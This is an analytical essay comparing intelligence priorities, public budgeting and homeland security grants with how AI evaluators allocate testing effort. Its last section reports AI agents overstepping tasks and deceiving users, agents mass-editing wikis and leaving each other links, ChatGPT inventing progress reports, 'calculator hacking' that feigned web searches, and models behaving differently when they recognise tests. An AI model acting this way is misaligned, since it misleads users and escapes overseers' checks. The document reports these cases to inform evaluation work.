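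Priorities are tied more loosely to budgets. Under the directive, they must "inform" how agencies plan and spend, but no rule sets how much money each priority should get. Agencies also have to serve their own departments. Kringen (2015) concluded in *Keeping Watch on the World*, an article in the CIA's journal, that spending follows the framework only imperfectly. Agencies also plan their budgets years in advance. According to Abdalla and Davies (2021), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate*, American agencies may be using or preparing as many as eight yearly budgets at once. Agencies can therefore redirect a satellite toward a new priority long before they have the money to hire another linguist for it.

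The directive calls for routine reviews but doesn't set their frequency. Between reviews, the Director can change a priority to deal with something new, and managers can propose subjects to add or cut back.

### The tiers of 1995

The framework replaced a simpler ranking that President Clinton set out in March 1995 in Presidential Decision Directive 35, when the Cold War was over and intelligence budgets were shrinking. According to FAS's *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements* (1995), Tier 0 was for warning and crises, and Tier 4 was for countries of almost no interest to the United States. Support for military operations came first, followed by hostile countries and then threats that cross borders, such as terrorism and drug trafficking. The directive also named targets on which agencies would not collect intelligence.

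Within about a year, staff of the House intelligence committee concluded that the tiers had made matters worse. According to Abdalla and Davies, the staff's two main complaints were that coverage of low-tier subjects had suffered badly and that Tier 0, meant for short crises, had filled up with long conflicts. Agencies hurried to serve the top tiers even where they were better equipped for the lower ones. They assumed that somebody else was watching the rest, but nobody had the job of checking. A country with hardly any coverage could quickly become urgent, as Somalia and Rwanda already had.

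The government responded in October 1996 by adding "global coverage", a commitment to keep some watch everywhere and to add people in a crisis. Nearly twenty years later, Kringen thought this had only partly worked. Each agency weighed global coverage against its other duties, so the agencies invested too little in shared basic knowledge. The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks also do not specify how much effort is required.

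The tiers also became outdated. A working group was supposed to review Tier 0 at least every quarter and the next tier every year, but Abdalla and Davies say presidential review soon lapsed. On 10 September 2001, Afghanistan was still in Tier 3, and the US military had not ordered a new map of it for four years.

Terrorism was near the top of the same list, so the danger from al-Qaeda ranked high by topic but low by location, because the group was based in Afghanistan. President Bush replaced the tiers in February 2003. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), a staff newsletter from the agency that intercepts communications, explained that the new matrix tied each issue to particular places or organisations. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by ranking cyber first but testing only the leading closed models, when criminals may prefer a model they can download.

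Intelligence agencies are plausibly more likely to be surprised by subjects they rank low, but it is hard to tell how much more likely. Abdalla and Davies cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who suggested that a priority list is almost a forecast of failure, because whatever is at the bottom is most likely to go wrong. Kringen also thought surprise more likely where agencies had spent less. The evidence comes mostly from inquiries into failures, which, like collections of AI incidents, leave out the neglected subjects where nothing went wrong.

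A low rank can also be a political choice. American presidents in the 1970s kept Iran a low intelligence priority because they needed the Shah's help against the Soviet Union and he wanted them to stay out of Iranian affairs. According to Abdalla and Davies, intelligence officials pressed for years to raise Iran's priority and got the necessary permissions only two months before the Shah fell. In a more disputed case, an unnamed official told The Washington Times (2010) that the White House had lowered China from "Pri-1" to "Pri-2" to ease Chinese complaints.

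### Why the top of the list fills up

Mark Lowenthal, a former CIA official who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, calls one common problem "priority creep". Subjects low on the priority list get few resources, so officials who care about them argue for moving them up. Hardly anyone argues for moving a subject down, because they would be blamed if something happened there. The upper levels gradually fill, and a high priority stops meaning much.

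Fingar inherited such a list. Almost 2,300 cells, about a quarter of the grid, had a priority above zero. His first instruction was to reduce the number, because he could not seriously defend 2,300 "priorities". His staff cut the list substantially, above all in the two highest categories, but it stayed very long because policymakers wanted support on so many issues. James Clapper, then head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, had also complained in 1995 that new tasks kept arriving and nobody ever told him what he could stop doing.

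This makes OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 unusual, whatever its merits. An organisation that only adds risks to its list will spread its testers more thinly each year or quietly stop giving some listed risks serious attention.

Lowenthal also complains about urgent requests from outside the plan, which intelligence officers call ad hocs. A coup or a question from the President moves an issue to the top of the priority list. One ad hoc does little harm, but when they come every week, they repeatedly take the same analysts and satellites away from planned work, which never gets done.

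Fingar's lecture helps explain why officials make so many of these requests. No official wants to know less about his own subject than a colleague, a foreign counterpart or a member of Congress does, so policymakers ask for the latest news even when it matters little. Analysts supply more of it than necessary to keep their readers' confidence. Some policymakers ask for longer-range work, but not at the expense of the daily briefing.

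Abdalla and Davies describe the formal version of an ad hoc request as a temporary "mandate shift", which brings money, permissions and cooperation to a neglected subject during a crisis. They count the rapid evacuation of Americans from Rwanda in 1994 as a success. But they say the new priority should be added to the existing ones, not replace them. Unless extra staff are assigned to it, someone's planned work has to be delayed or dropped, and the formal list of priorities won't show whose.

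### The call to war in 1998

On 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, George Tenet wrote to his senior staff: "We are at war. I want no resources or people spared in this effort." As Director of Central Intelligence, Tenet ran the CIA and was nominally in charge of the other US intelligence agencies. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, found that the memo did little to mobilise the CIA or the other agencies.

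Part of the trouble was confusion about who had to act. Tenet addressed the memo to CIA officials and to his deputy for the wider group of intelligence agencies, and the deputy faxed a version to the heads of the major agencies. Only a handful of people received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) believed it applied only to the CIA, since nobody had told him his own agency was falling short. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, because they were already doing all they could.

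The deeper problem was that Congress had not given Tenet control of the other agencies' budgets. Many of those agencies belonged to the Defense Department, and he knew little about how they spent their money. The commission also criticised his strategy, which was to rebuild the whole CIA after years of cuts. He believed this would help counterterrorism along with everything else. Some officials told the commission that this approach could leave the most urgent work without enough support. It also gave members of Congress who wanted to pay for counterterrorism no specific plan to fund.

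In a memo to the CIA's inspector general, Tenet (2005) rejected much of this account, arguing that counterterrorism had grown while most other work shrank. He wrote that counterterrorism funding tripled during the 1990s, although the national intelligence budget fell by 10% after inflation. By August 2001, the CIA had the equivalent of 700 officers working on counterterrorism. He also said the 1998 memo led to a new operational plan and a daily meeting of collection managers on al-Qaeda.

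Tenet was defending his own record, but his figures and the commission's finding can both be right. Effort moved towards terrorism over a decade of yearly budgets. The memo was an attempt to speed this up, and Tenet's description of the rules shows why that was hard. To move money between agencies during the year, he needed agreement from the agencies' directors, the White House budget office, the Secretary of Defense and six committees of Congress. This took months, so he did not see such transfers as a way to meet an urgent need. He also did not think he could reorder the national priorities himself, because they came from a presidential directive that the White House showed no wish to reopen.

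Moving people was as hard as moving money. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for long-range analysis of al-Qaeda in July 2001. Officials saw the decision to add about ten analysts as a major bureaucratic victory, but the centre struggled to find them. The branch's chief started work on 10 September, the day before the 9/11 attacks.

The same government acted quickly in December 1999, when Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The FBI, which normally passed on almost nothing, shared information freely, and airport managers and local police received kinds of warnings they had never seen before. The commission attributes this response to widely shared news of real arrests and to public nervousness about the new millennium.

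The alert ended within weeks. In January 2000, the CIA lost track of two men in Bangkok who later took part in the September 2001 attacks. The head of its al-Qaeda unit thought his overworked staff might have let up after the strain of the alert. A surge that relies on the same people working longer hours can weaken the work it was meant to support.

### What the FBI and MI5 gave up

After September 2001, the FBI moved effort on a larger scale than Tenet had managed. In May 2002 its director, Robert Mueller, announced that it would transfer 518 agents from ordinary crime, mostly to counterterrorism. Of these, 400 came from drug investigations, 59 from white-collar crime and 59 from violent crime.

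The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the effects in 2004 and 2005. By fiscal year 2004 the FBI had about 2,200 fewer agents working on traditional crime than in 2000, nearly twice the number it had formally reassigned. It opened 34,451 criminal cases in 2004, down 45% from 62,782 in 2000. The reviewers found a gap in investigations of financial crimes such as bank fraud.

These figures measure activity, not harm. The FBI meant to drop minor cases, and in drug enforcement another federal agency already did much the same work. In fraud, however, few local police forces could take over a complicated financial case. The harm from moving effort out of an area thus depended heavily on who else was working there. The formal allocation showed only about half of the actual transfers, so outsiders relying on it would have underestimated the shift.

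Britain's domestic security service, MI5, made a similar change and later had to move effort back. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published the figures in its 2020 report on Russia. MI5 once spent around 20% of its effort on hostile activity by foreign states. As Islamist terrorism grew, that share fell to 16% in 2001/02, 10.7% in 2003/04 and 3% in 2008/09. It rose back to 14.5% by 2013/14.

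MI5 grew substantially in those years, so the number of people working on hostile states fell less sharply than their share. Even so, the share reached its lowest point two years after Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died of radioactive poisoning in London in November 2006. The committee recognised how much pressure terrorism had put on the agencies, but concluded that the government had badly underestimated Russia.

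More recent public figures describe MI5's caseload. In October 2024 its director general, Ken McCallum, reported that investigations of state threats had risen by 48% in a year. A year later he reported a 35% rise in the number of people under investigation for state threat activity. The terrorist threat had not receded, so MI5 has two demanding areas at once. The caseload figures do not show how it divides its officers between them or where it assigns new ones.

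The FBI and MI5 both shifted effort towards terrorism after attacks that nobody could dispute. The shift back towards hostile states was slower, although a murder in London had given clear warning. One likely reason is that terrorism was still killing people, so moving an officer to cover Russia meant taking them off obviously important work.

### The case for leaving priorities alone

Agencies have good reasons not to chase every warning. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before the September 11 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that there were tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorists, and probably hundreds of thousands. A report that terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon would have been one more speculative theory among them. The commission cautioned that hindsight makes the important signal look much clearer than it was.

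As a rough example, suppose an agency moves ten analysts to a new threat for six months. It loses 60 analyst-months of their old work, and perhaps another 20 while they learn the new subject. If a real threat makes their help worth 400 analyst-months of ordinary work, the move is worthwhile only when the alarm has at least a 20% chance of being right. Very few of Clarke's warnings could have met that standard. A smaller first step, such as giving one analyst a week to check, is worthwhile at much lower odds.

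Expertise is the other reason for stability, because an agency that lets its Russian speakers go during a quiet decade can't replace their experience in a month. Kringen thought it unrealistic to expect an agency to have experienced, fully trained analysts ready for a sudden crisis in a neglected country. Small teams also tend to keep to familiar lines of analysis, and colleagues seldom challenge their judgements. Tenet complained that Congress and the White House liked the idea of surging to meet new threats and paid for it with emergency money, which made it hard to build lasting programmes.

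This argument supports keeping a base of specialists in every important area, including those that look quiet. It gives much less support to keeping the existing shares. MI5's 3% resulted from years of moving effort towards the most pressing threat, and a guaranteed minimum would have limited the fall. But freezing every share in 2000 would have kept hundreds of FBI agents on drug cases after the attacks.

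Kringen suggested that thinly staffed teams covering low-priority countries should concentrate on warning of major changes and preparing for a crisis. Agencies usually have these teams write the same kinds of report as the larger teams covering high-priority countries. Instead, agencies could regularly ask them what might suddenly make their country important, and rehearse the response with collectors and policymakers. Agencies often held such exercises for top priorities but rarely for others.

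### How far does the comparison hold?

Intelligence agencies study people who hide and who change their behaviour when they suspect that somebody is watching. An agency can't go back to record a meeting it missed, whereas an AI evaluator has access to the model and can repeat a test. Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, but even then the evaluator can change the test and try again.

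This makes it easier for AI testers to avoid neglecting low tiers, at least where cheap automated tests exist. An intelligence agency that wants even a minimal view of a closed country may need years to recruit a single source. AI testers lose this advantage where a risk area has no working test, or where the only convincing evidence comes from a long laboratory trial.

An intelligence agency that raises a country's priority does not need that country's permission to study it, whereas outside AI evaluators mostly depend on developers for early access to models. If a government institute decides that biology deserves more attention, it may be unable to get the models it most needs to test without their safeguards. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill could also face some of the pressure that kept Iran low on the American list, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

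The two fields also differ in who can give orders. The head of a single evaluation organisation has authority more like Mueller's than Tenet's, and both AISI and Anthropic reassigned staff quickly after the agent incidents of summer 2026. But nobody has authority across the whole field, even the limited kind that Tenet had. If AISI declared an emergency in one risk area, the AI companies, CAISI and the European Commission's contractors could each assume the message was meant for somebody else.

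AI evaluators also have less time to correct a mistake. MI5 took five years to raise its effort on hostile states from 3% to 14.5%. At the growth rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double more than twelve times in five years.

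## How quickly do public budgets follow changing threats?

The US intelligence chief can reorder the agencies' priority list at any time, but funding changes through yearly budgets, which mostly repeat the previous year's. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1960s and have argued for decades about why most programmes' budgets change little from year to year while a few change enormously.

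### Last year's budget as the starting point

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in 1964 that the main cause of this year's budget is last year's budget, a view called incrementalism. On this view, officials treat most of an agency's existing money as settled and argue over a small increase, which they expect to share out fairly evenly. *Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002) sets out the incrementalists' reasons. Small changes are easy to reverse if they turn out badly, and people can plan around them. They also suit American government, where institutions with overlapping powers have to compromise.

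Wildavsky doubted that a more rational method was possible. In 1940 the political scientist V. O. Key asked on what basis a government should give money to one activity instead of another. Jones and McCaffery (1994), in *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting*, recount that Wildavsky thought nobody could ever answer this with a general theory. An evaluator dividing tests between cyber and biology risks faces a version of Key's question.

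In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned incrementalism into equations, which they tested on 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it got last year, and Congress grants a fixed multiple of what the agency asks for:

request this year = b × grant last year + random error

grant this year = a × request this year + random error

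Suppose an agency got $100 million last year, and each year it asks for 8% more than its last budget and gets 95% of its request. This year it asks for $108 million and gets $102.6 million. At that rate, its budget grows by 2.6% a year and takes 27 years to double. If every agency asks for the same percentage increase and gets the same percentage of its request, their shares of the total never change. If one agency's budget starts at 20% of the total and grows by 10% a year while the rest grow by 2.6%, it takes ten years to reach a third of the total.

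Rules of this kind fitted the record closely, with a correlation above 0.9 for most agencies, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agency's requests rose steadily from $100 million to $300 million over 17 years, and Congress granted a random amount within 10% of each request, requests and grants would still have a correlation of about 0.98 because both tripled.

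Wanat (1974) tested how much the correlations could prove and concluded that they did not show agencies and Congress acting strategically over the budget. The correlations could be explained by costs that agencies can't avoid. Congress pays these almost automatically each year, so requests keep rising a little.

The other weakness is that researchers had mostly failed to define "small", as Anderson and Harbridge point out in *Incrementalism in Appropriations*. Whether a change looks small also depends on which level of the budget is measured. If a department cuts one $50 million programme by 40% and raises another by the same amount, its total stays the same while both programmes change drastically. Similarly, a government's AI testing institute could halve its biology team in a year when its total budget stayed flat.

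### Long calm and sudden jumps

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner proposed a rival account, punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability end in large, abrupt changes. The incrementalists Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky had also allowed for such changes. They let their multiples shift between "epochs", and wrote in 1974 that budgets respond abruptly to society's needs once enough pressure has built up. They attributed the shifts to outside events, whereas Jones and colleagues argue that the way governments make decisions also matters, because it can delay or exaggerate the response to an event.

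Researchers can compare the two accounts by collecting thousands of yearly percentage changes in budgets and plotting how often each size occurs. If budgets adjusted to many small, independent pressures, the plot would look roughly like a normal, bell-shaped curve. The plot of real budget changes has a taller, narrower peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and many more extreme ones. Under a normal curve, a change at least four standard deviations from the average is about 700 times rarer than one at least two away. A budget record with dozens of changes that large can't plausibly come from a normal curve.

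Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, looked for this pattern in several Western democracies. They found it in presidential and parliamentary systems and in national and local government, though local budgets were less prone to jumps. In most countries, increases were more abrupt than cuts. They concluded that the changes followed a power law, in which frequency falls by a constant factor each time size doubles. If that factor is four, a change twice as large is a quarter as common, so very large changes are unusual but still happen occasionally.

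Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), which warns that the usual graphical test for a power law, a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, can mislead. Budget changes may instead follow another long-tailed distribution. The distinction hardly matters for budget planning, since either distribution includes far more large changes than a normal one.

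Jones and colleagues argued in 2002 that officials can seriously reconsider only a few subjects at a time, and that they judge each subject by a few of its features. Evidence about other features has little effect until a crisis, a campaign or new decision-makers draw attention to it. Officials then rethink the whole subject and often change the budget a great deal. American institutions add to the delay because a change usually requires enough support to overcome people who benefit from the present arrangement.

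If a danger grows by 10% a year and nobody reconsiders its budget for five years, the budget must then rise by 61% in a single year to catch up. Officials who reconsider it during a scare, and look only at the feature that alarmed them, may raise it by much more than that and take the money from something that still needs it. The budget may then stay too large for several years.

Jones and colleagues also expect more jumps in the budgets of single programmes than in a government's total budget. A president and Congress can cut every agency's budget at once, while a crisis in one bureau rarely changes the total. Even a major war may have little effect on a long trend. Defence's share of the US federal budget fell from 1952 to 1975, and the Vietnam War slowed the decline only in 1965 and 1966. Payments to individuals, such as pensions, rose from 24% of the budget to 43% during Richard Nixon's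 five and a half years as president.

Government spending on AI testing is too new for this kind of statistical analysis. CAISI's regular budget has been flat for three years, and Britain announced £120 million for AISI in one day. Both would fit the pattern, but two agencies are too few to establish it.

### The Army, Navy and Air Force

Critics of American defence spending often say it follows a "rule of thirds", in which the Army, Navy and Air Force each get about the same amount whatever the country's strategy. The dispute over this split intensified in 2021, when some analysts wanted to move money from the Army to ships and aircraft that could deter China.

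The record does not support a fixed rule. In the table, the Navy's share includes the Marine Corps. Most of the money not shown in each row went to defence-wide bodies outside the three services.

| Fiscal years | Army | Navy | Air Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1964, average | 26% | 29% | 43% | Heritage Foundation |
| Decade after the Vietnam War, average | 25% | 33% | 30% | Heritage Foundation |
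| 1990–2000, average | 26% | 31% | 29% | Heritage Foundation |
| 1999 | 24.6% | 30.1% | 29.4% | Air Force Magazine |
| Two decades after September 2001, average | 30% | 27% | 26% | Heritage Foundation |
| 2009, request | 27% | 29% | 28% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2014–2018, planned for every year | 24.6% | 29.6% | 27.4% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

The averages come from the Heritage Foundation's *Carving Up the Defense Budget* (2021), a commentary from a conservative think tank, which argues that each service's share follows strategy. The Air Force had the most money when it was chiefly responsible for nuclear deterrence, and the Army's share grew during the land wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense One's *The 'Rule of Thirds' Is Bunk* (2021) agrees. Excluding defence-wide money, it puts the Air Force's share at nearly 49% in 1957, and finds no year since the Air Force became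 independent in 1947 in which the three services got equal shares.

The ordinary budget was much steadier than these averages suggest. Air Force Magazine's *The Defense Budget at a Glance* (2000) puts the Army's share at 24.6% in 1999. A later chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the same share for 2014 and repeats every service's percentage for each year to 2018. In between, the Army's share rose to 27% in the 2009 request, as reported by the same magazine, but it later fell back. Most of the money for the wars came on top of the ordinary budget, and this extra money caused the large rise in the Army's total.

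Freedberg calculates in *Army To Navy* that the Army got 31.5% of the three services' combined funding in 2019, the Navy 34.5% and the Air Force 34.0%. Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the Navy, described this as about a third each, while the Army's supporters stressed that it already got the least. On the same basis, the 2014 plan gave them 30%, 36% and 34%. No service's share changed by more than about two percentage points between 2014 and 2019, although the Pentagon had by then made China and Russia its priority. War funding may not be counted the same way in both sets of figures, so the true change could be somewhat larger.

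Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the services' budget shares differed greatly between eras but barely moved within a five-year plan. The commentaries show that shares changed along with strategy, but not that the money arrived promptly. The Army became the best-funded service in 2004, the third budget year after the September 2001 attacks, and remained so until 2014, more than two years after American troops had left Iraq.

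Much of the long-term change came from the growth of defence-wide bodies rather than from shifts between the services. Their share of the budget rose from 1.5% in 1948 to 17.9% in 2020. Rumbaugh (2020) describes how the government moved health care, special operations and missile defence from the services to separate organisations. Setting up a new organisation for a new mission may have been easier than making a service give up its share. Similarly, the European Commission planned a new evaluation capacity for cyber and left its existing contract lots unchanged.

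Each military service's share of the defense budget is also a poor measure of how spending responds to threats. The Navy and the Air Force both maintain nuclear weapons, and both could fight China, so either could shift from one enemy to another without any change in its share. An AI testing budget divided into cyber, biology and manipulation is less able to respond to a new threat without changing its shares, because a biology specialist can't usefully test a hacking agent.

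### Homeland security grants

American grants for terrorism preparedness are a closer parallel, since Congress began with a guaranteed minimum and the government later tried to distribute the rest according to measured risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs one programme for states and another for large cities. The 0.75% guarantee that Bier discussed dated from 2001 and covered only the state programme. The 9/11 Commission wanted funding to be based on risk and vulnerability instead, but the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Funding in Homeland Security Grant Legislation* found that after 2003 only the city programme used risk to allocate money.

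In 2007 Congress cut each state's guaranteed minimum for 2008 by about 5%. It halved the percentage, from 0.75% to 0.375%, but applied it to both programmes' money combined instead of the state money alone. With $861 million for states and $782 million for cities, the minimum came to about $6.2 million per state, compared with $6.5 million under the old rule.

The minimum then took up a larger share of the state programme by accident. States receive it only from that programme, so its share grows whenever Congress cuts state grants more than city grants, as it did after 2010. The risk formula decided 63% of state money in 2009, 51% in 2012 and 55% in 2018, according to *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2012, risk determined $56,000 of New Mexico's $2.8 million and about 95% of New York's $55.6 million.

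The formula itself also took years to improve.

| Fiscal years | How DHS scored risk |
|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | Mostly population |
| 2004–2005 | Threat + critical infrastructure + population density |
| 2006 | Threat × vulnerability × consequences |
| 2007–2008 | The same, with vulnerability set at 1.0 everywhere |
| 2011 | A measured vulnerability index added |
| 2018 | Crowded places and remoteness added; less weight for very dense cities |

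Vulnerability means the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. DHS scored it as 1.0 everywhere, arguing that people move freely around the country, so most places are equally open to attack. As a result, only threat and consequences affected the ranking. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2008) judged the method reasonable overall but objected to the assumption of equal vulnerability. Suppose two cities face the same threat and would suffer the same losses, but an attack would succeed 30% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The second city has twice the risk, but the formula would give both the same score.

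DHS accepted the criticism in 2008 and began using a vulnerability index in 2011. An AI evaluator would repeat DHS's earlier mistake by assuming that safeguards work equally well against every kind of misuse.

Other parts of the formula reflected the 2001 attack long after the danger had changed. The weight given to population density favoured cities with tall buildings, which suited a repeat of the attack on the World Trade Center. FEMA, the emergency agency within DHS that manages the grants, reduced that weight and added an index of crowded "soft targets" in 2018, five years after two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon. In 2008 the threat score also drew on intelligence going back to September 2001. Using such a long record makes the score more stable, but old plots can keep affecting it years after the plotters have been imprisoned.

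Past grants still influenced new ones despite risk scoring. When DHS redrew city boundaries in 2008 and the rankings changed, it raised the number of eligible areas from 45 to 60, partly so that no city would lose its grant. It kept its rule that the top tier gets 55% of the money and the lower tier 45%. The lower tier grew from 39 areas to 53 but shared only slightly more money, so its average grant fell from about $8.6 million to $6.6 million.

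Congress later reversed course and told FEMA to fund only the cities that make up 85% of national risk. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago ranked in the top three every year from 2014 to 2018. Lower down, many cities have nearly equal scores, so a slight change can move a city across the cut-off. San Antonio received grants in 2008, 2009, 2014, 2017 and 2018, but not in the years between. Projects under this programme run for two to three years. If AI risk areas below a cut-off were dropped, funding for small testing teams could start and stop in the same way.

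In 2013 FEMA began grouping cities with similar risk scores into funding bands. A city can rise or fall several places in the ranking and keep its grant as long as its score stays close to those of the other cities in its band. This prevents grant changes that mostly reflect noise, while a large change in risk can still move a city to another band.

Neither GAO review shows whether the formulas made anyone safer. In 2018 GAO found that FEMA had not fully documented the reasons for its weights, tested how much changing them would alter the scores, or arranged an outside review. A testing organisation that adopts a risk formula would also need to maintain it, because a formula can go out of date just as a set of shares can.

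### Attempts to make budgets move faster

Zero-based budgeting is meant to counter incrementalism by requiring officials to justify each programme's whole budget, not just the increase. The US Department of Agriculture tried it in the early 1960s, and officials later told Wildavsky and Arthur Hammond in interviews that it had led to a great deal of extra work and very few changes in spending. President Carter extended a version to the whole federal government in 1977, and the Reagan administration dropped it in 1981.

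The Agriculture trial is a single case, but there is good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Reviewing every programme at once spreads limited attention even more thinly and still does not answer Key's question of how to compare them. Reviewing one or two areas thoroughly each year would take less work.

Wildavsky also thought reformers were naive to treat a new procedure as a technical improvement. As Jones and McCaffery explain, he held that any reform that works must change who gets money, so the people who would lose have reason to resist it. He thought the Pentagon's elaborate planning system existed on paper but officials did not really follow it.

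There is better evidence for contingency funds. The extra money for Iraq and Afghanistan let the Army grow quickly without a fight over permanent budget shares, and the Army's share later came down again. But over time the Pentagon also used its war account for ordinary, lasting costs, which made the account harder to close. A contingency fund also speeds up only the arrival of new money and doesn't free up effort from an area that no longer needs it.

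Letting agencies move money during the year addresses that second problem, but legislatures usually limit them to small amounts. In fiscal 2024 Congress let the Defense Department transfer up to $6 billion under its general authority, less than 1% of the department's budget, and congressional committees must approve larger moves between programmes. Tenet had found such transfers too slow for an urgent threat because so many people had to agree.

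Late budgets further delay shifts in spending. When Congress misses its deadline, it normally passes a stopgap law that holds agencies near last year's spending and bars most new programmes, so last year's shares continue by default. Wildavsky found that Congress had passed the defence spending bill on time in only three of 15 years, and that the bill was 80 days late on average.

In March 2024, a commission that Congress had created to review defence budgeting proposed letting the Pentagon start some new programmes under a stopgap law, carry up to 5% of its operating money into the next year, and move larger sums without asking first. It also proposed arranging the budget by military capability, with fewer separate lines, so that a manager could shift money between two ways of doing the same job. These proposals identify where officials lose time, but they don't show how much time the changes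 would save.

### Why keep shares fixed?

The most practical argument for steady funding is predictability. A city that hires emergency planners for a three-year project needs to know that the grant will last, which is why FEMA introduced its bands. Testing organisations need the same assurance when they hire specialists and plan laboratory trials. Steady funding matters less where the work is short and staff can easily change tasks, as when running an automated question set on a new model.

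Fairness is a weaker reason for guaranteeing each risk area a share of AI testing than for guaranteeing each state a share of grants. People in New Mexico pay federal taxes and can reasonably expect some protection, however unlikely an attack there may be. In AI testing, the claim to protection belongs to the people a risk could harm rather than to the risk area itself. If those people are few or have little influence, a guaranteed share may be the only thing that keeps anyone testing for that harm.

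Fixed shares can also prevent an expensive mistake during a scare. If officials tend to ignore a subject for years and then overreact, limiting how much any share can change in one year reduces the overreaction, but it reduces a justified response just as much. Such a limit makes sense only where a danger grows slowly enough for several modest budget changes to catch up with it. Hacking ability was growing too fast for that, doubling in under five months by AISI's estimate.

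Lobbying is another reason to settle shares in advance, because people will lobby for money that is open to dispute every year. Members of Congress added money for breast cancer research and museums to the 1994 defence budget because they knew the bill had to pass. In a testing organisation, the pressure may come from ministers with a favourite issue or from team leaders who present their results as alarmingly as they can.

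In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied stronger pressure through its grants, announcing that it would withhold 20% of each recipient's homeland security grant until the recipient met new conditions on elections, including manual audits of ballots and citizenship checks on registered voters. DHS describes these conditions as protection against interference and cyberattack. In July, 25 states sued, alleging that the government was withholding hundreds of millions of dollars to force changes in election and immigration policy, according to CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* (2026). In September, GAO's *DHS Grants* reported that earlier pauses and terminations of the department's grants had disrupted some programmes.

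The 20% applies to the whole award, including the minimum that the law guarantees. That minimum protects a state with a low risk score, but the department can still withhold money for other reasons.

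## How can an evaluator find an unlisted risk and free the effort to test it?

A guaranteed minimum covers only the risks on the list. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, so no rule for dividing its budget among existing tests would have put any effort into testing for it. To test for an unlisted risk, an evaluator has to notice it and then have people and equipment available.

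### Ways of noticing a new risk

Horizon scanning means asking experts and partners what could go wrong. In its work on autonomous systems, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. AISI's horizon scanning identified child sexual abuse material as an emerging risk area. The institute published its approach to the problem on 17 December 2025, weeks before the misuse of Grok. The danger was already well known, so this showed modest foresight.

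Scanning misses whatever the experts fail to imagine. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared 869 recorded AI incidents with the risks that researchers and developers had written down. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' entries and only 4% of the developers'. Economic and environmental harm made up 18% of the researchers' entries but only 4% of the incidents. But slow harms rarely make the news, so that gap doesn't prove the researchers wrong. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that a long list of risks can look complete when it isn't.

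Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 cases, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave.

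Companies can also keep incidents out of the record. In 2026 outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks but chose not to disclose them, saying the case resembled others it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers then found agents leaving one another links on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki.

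Incident counts are a poor guide to how common a problem is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that one large database groups news stories within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news can appear as several. Incident reports are more useful as ideas for tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection that researchers use to check which kinds of failure existing test suites leave out.

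Analysis of real usage can reveal problems that nobody reports. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then work out whether the chatbot had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in such conversations. In one, it promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The method is much less suited to finding flattery, because a flattered user may leave happier.

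Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to run this kind of search before a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, they found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They aimed to detect behaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of replies. The method would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, or one that depends on a tool the older model never had.

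Anthropic's method for grouping conversations by theme has a similar limit. *Clio* (2024) reports that the method led staff to accounts that had broken the company's ban on political campaigning, but can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse.

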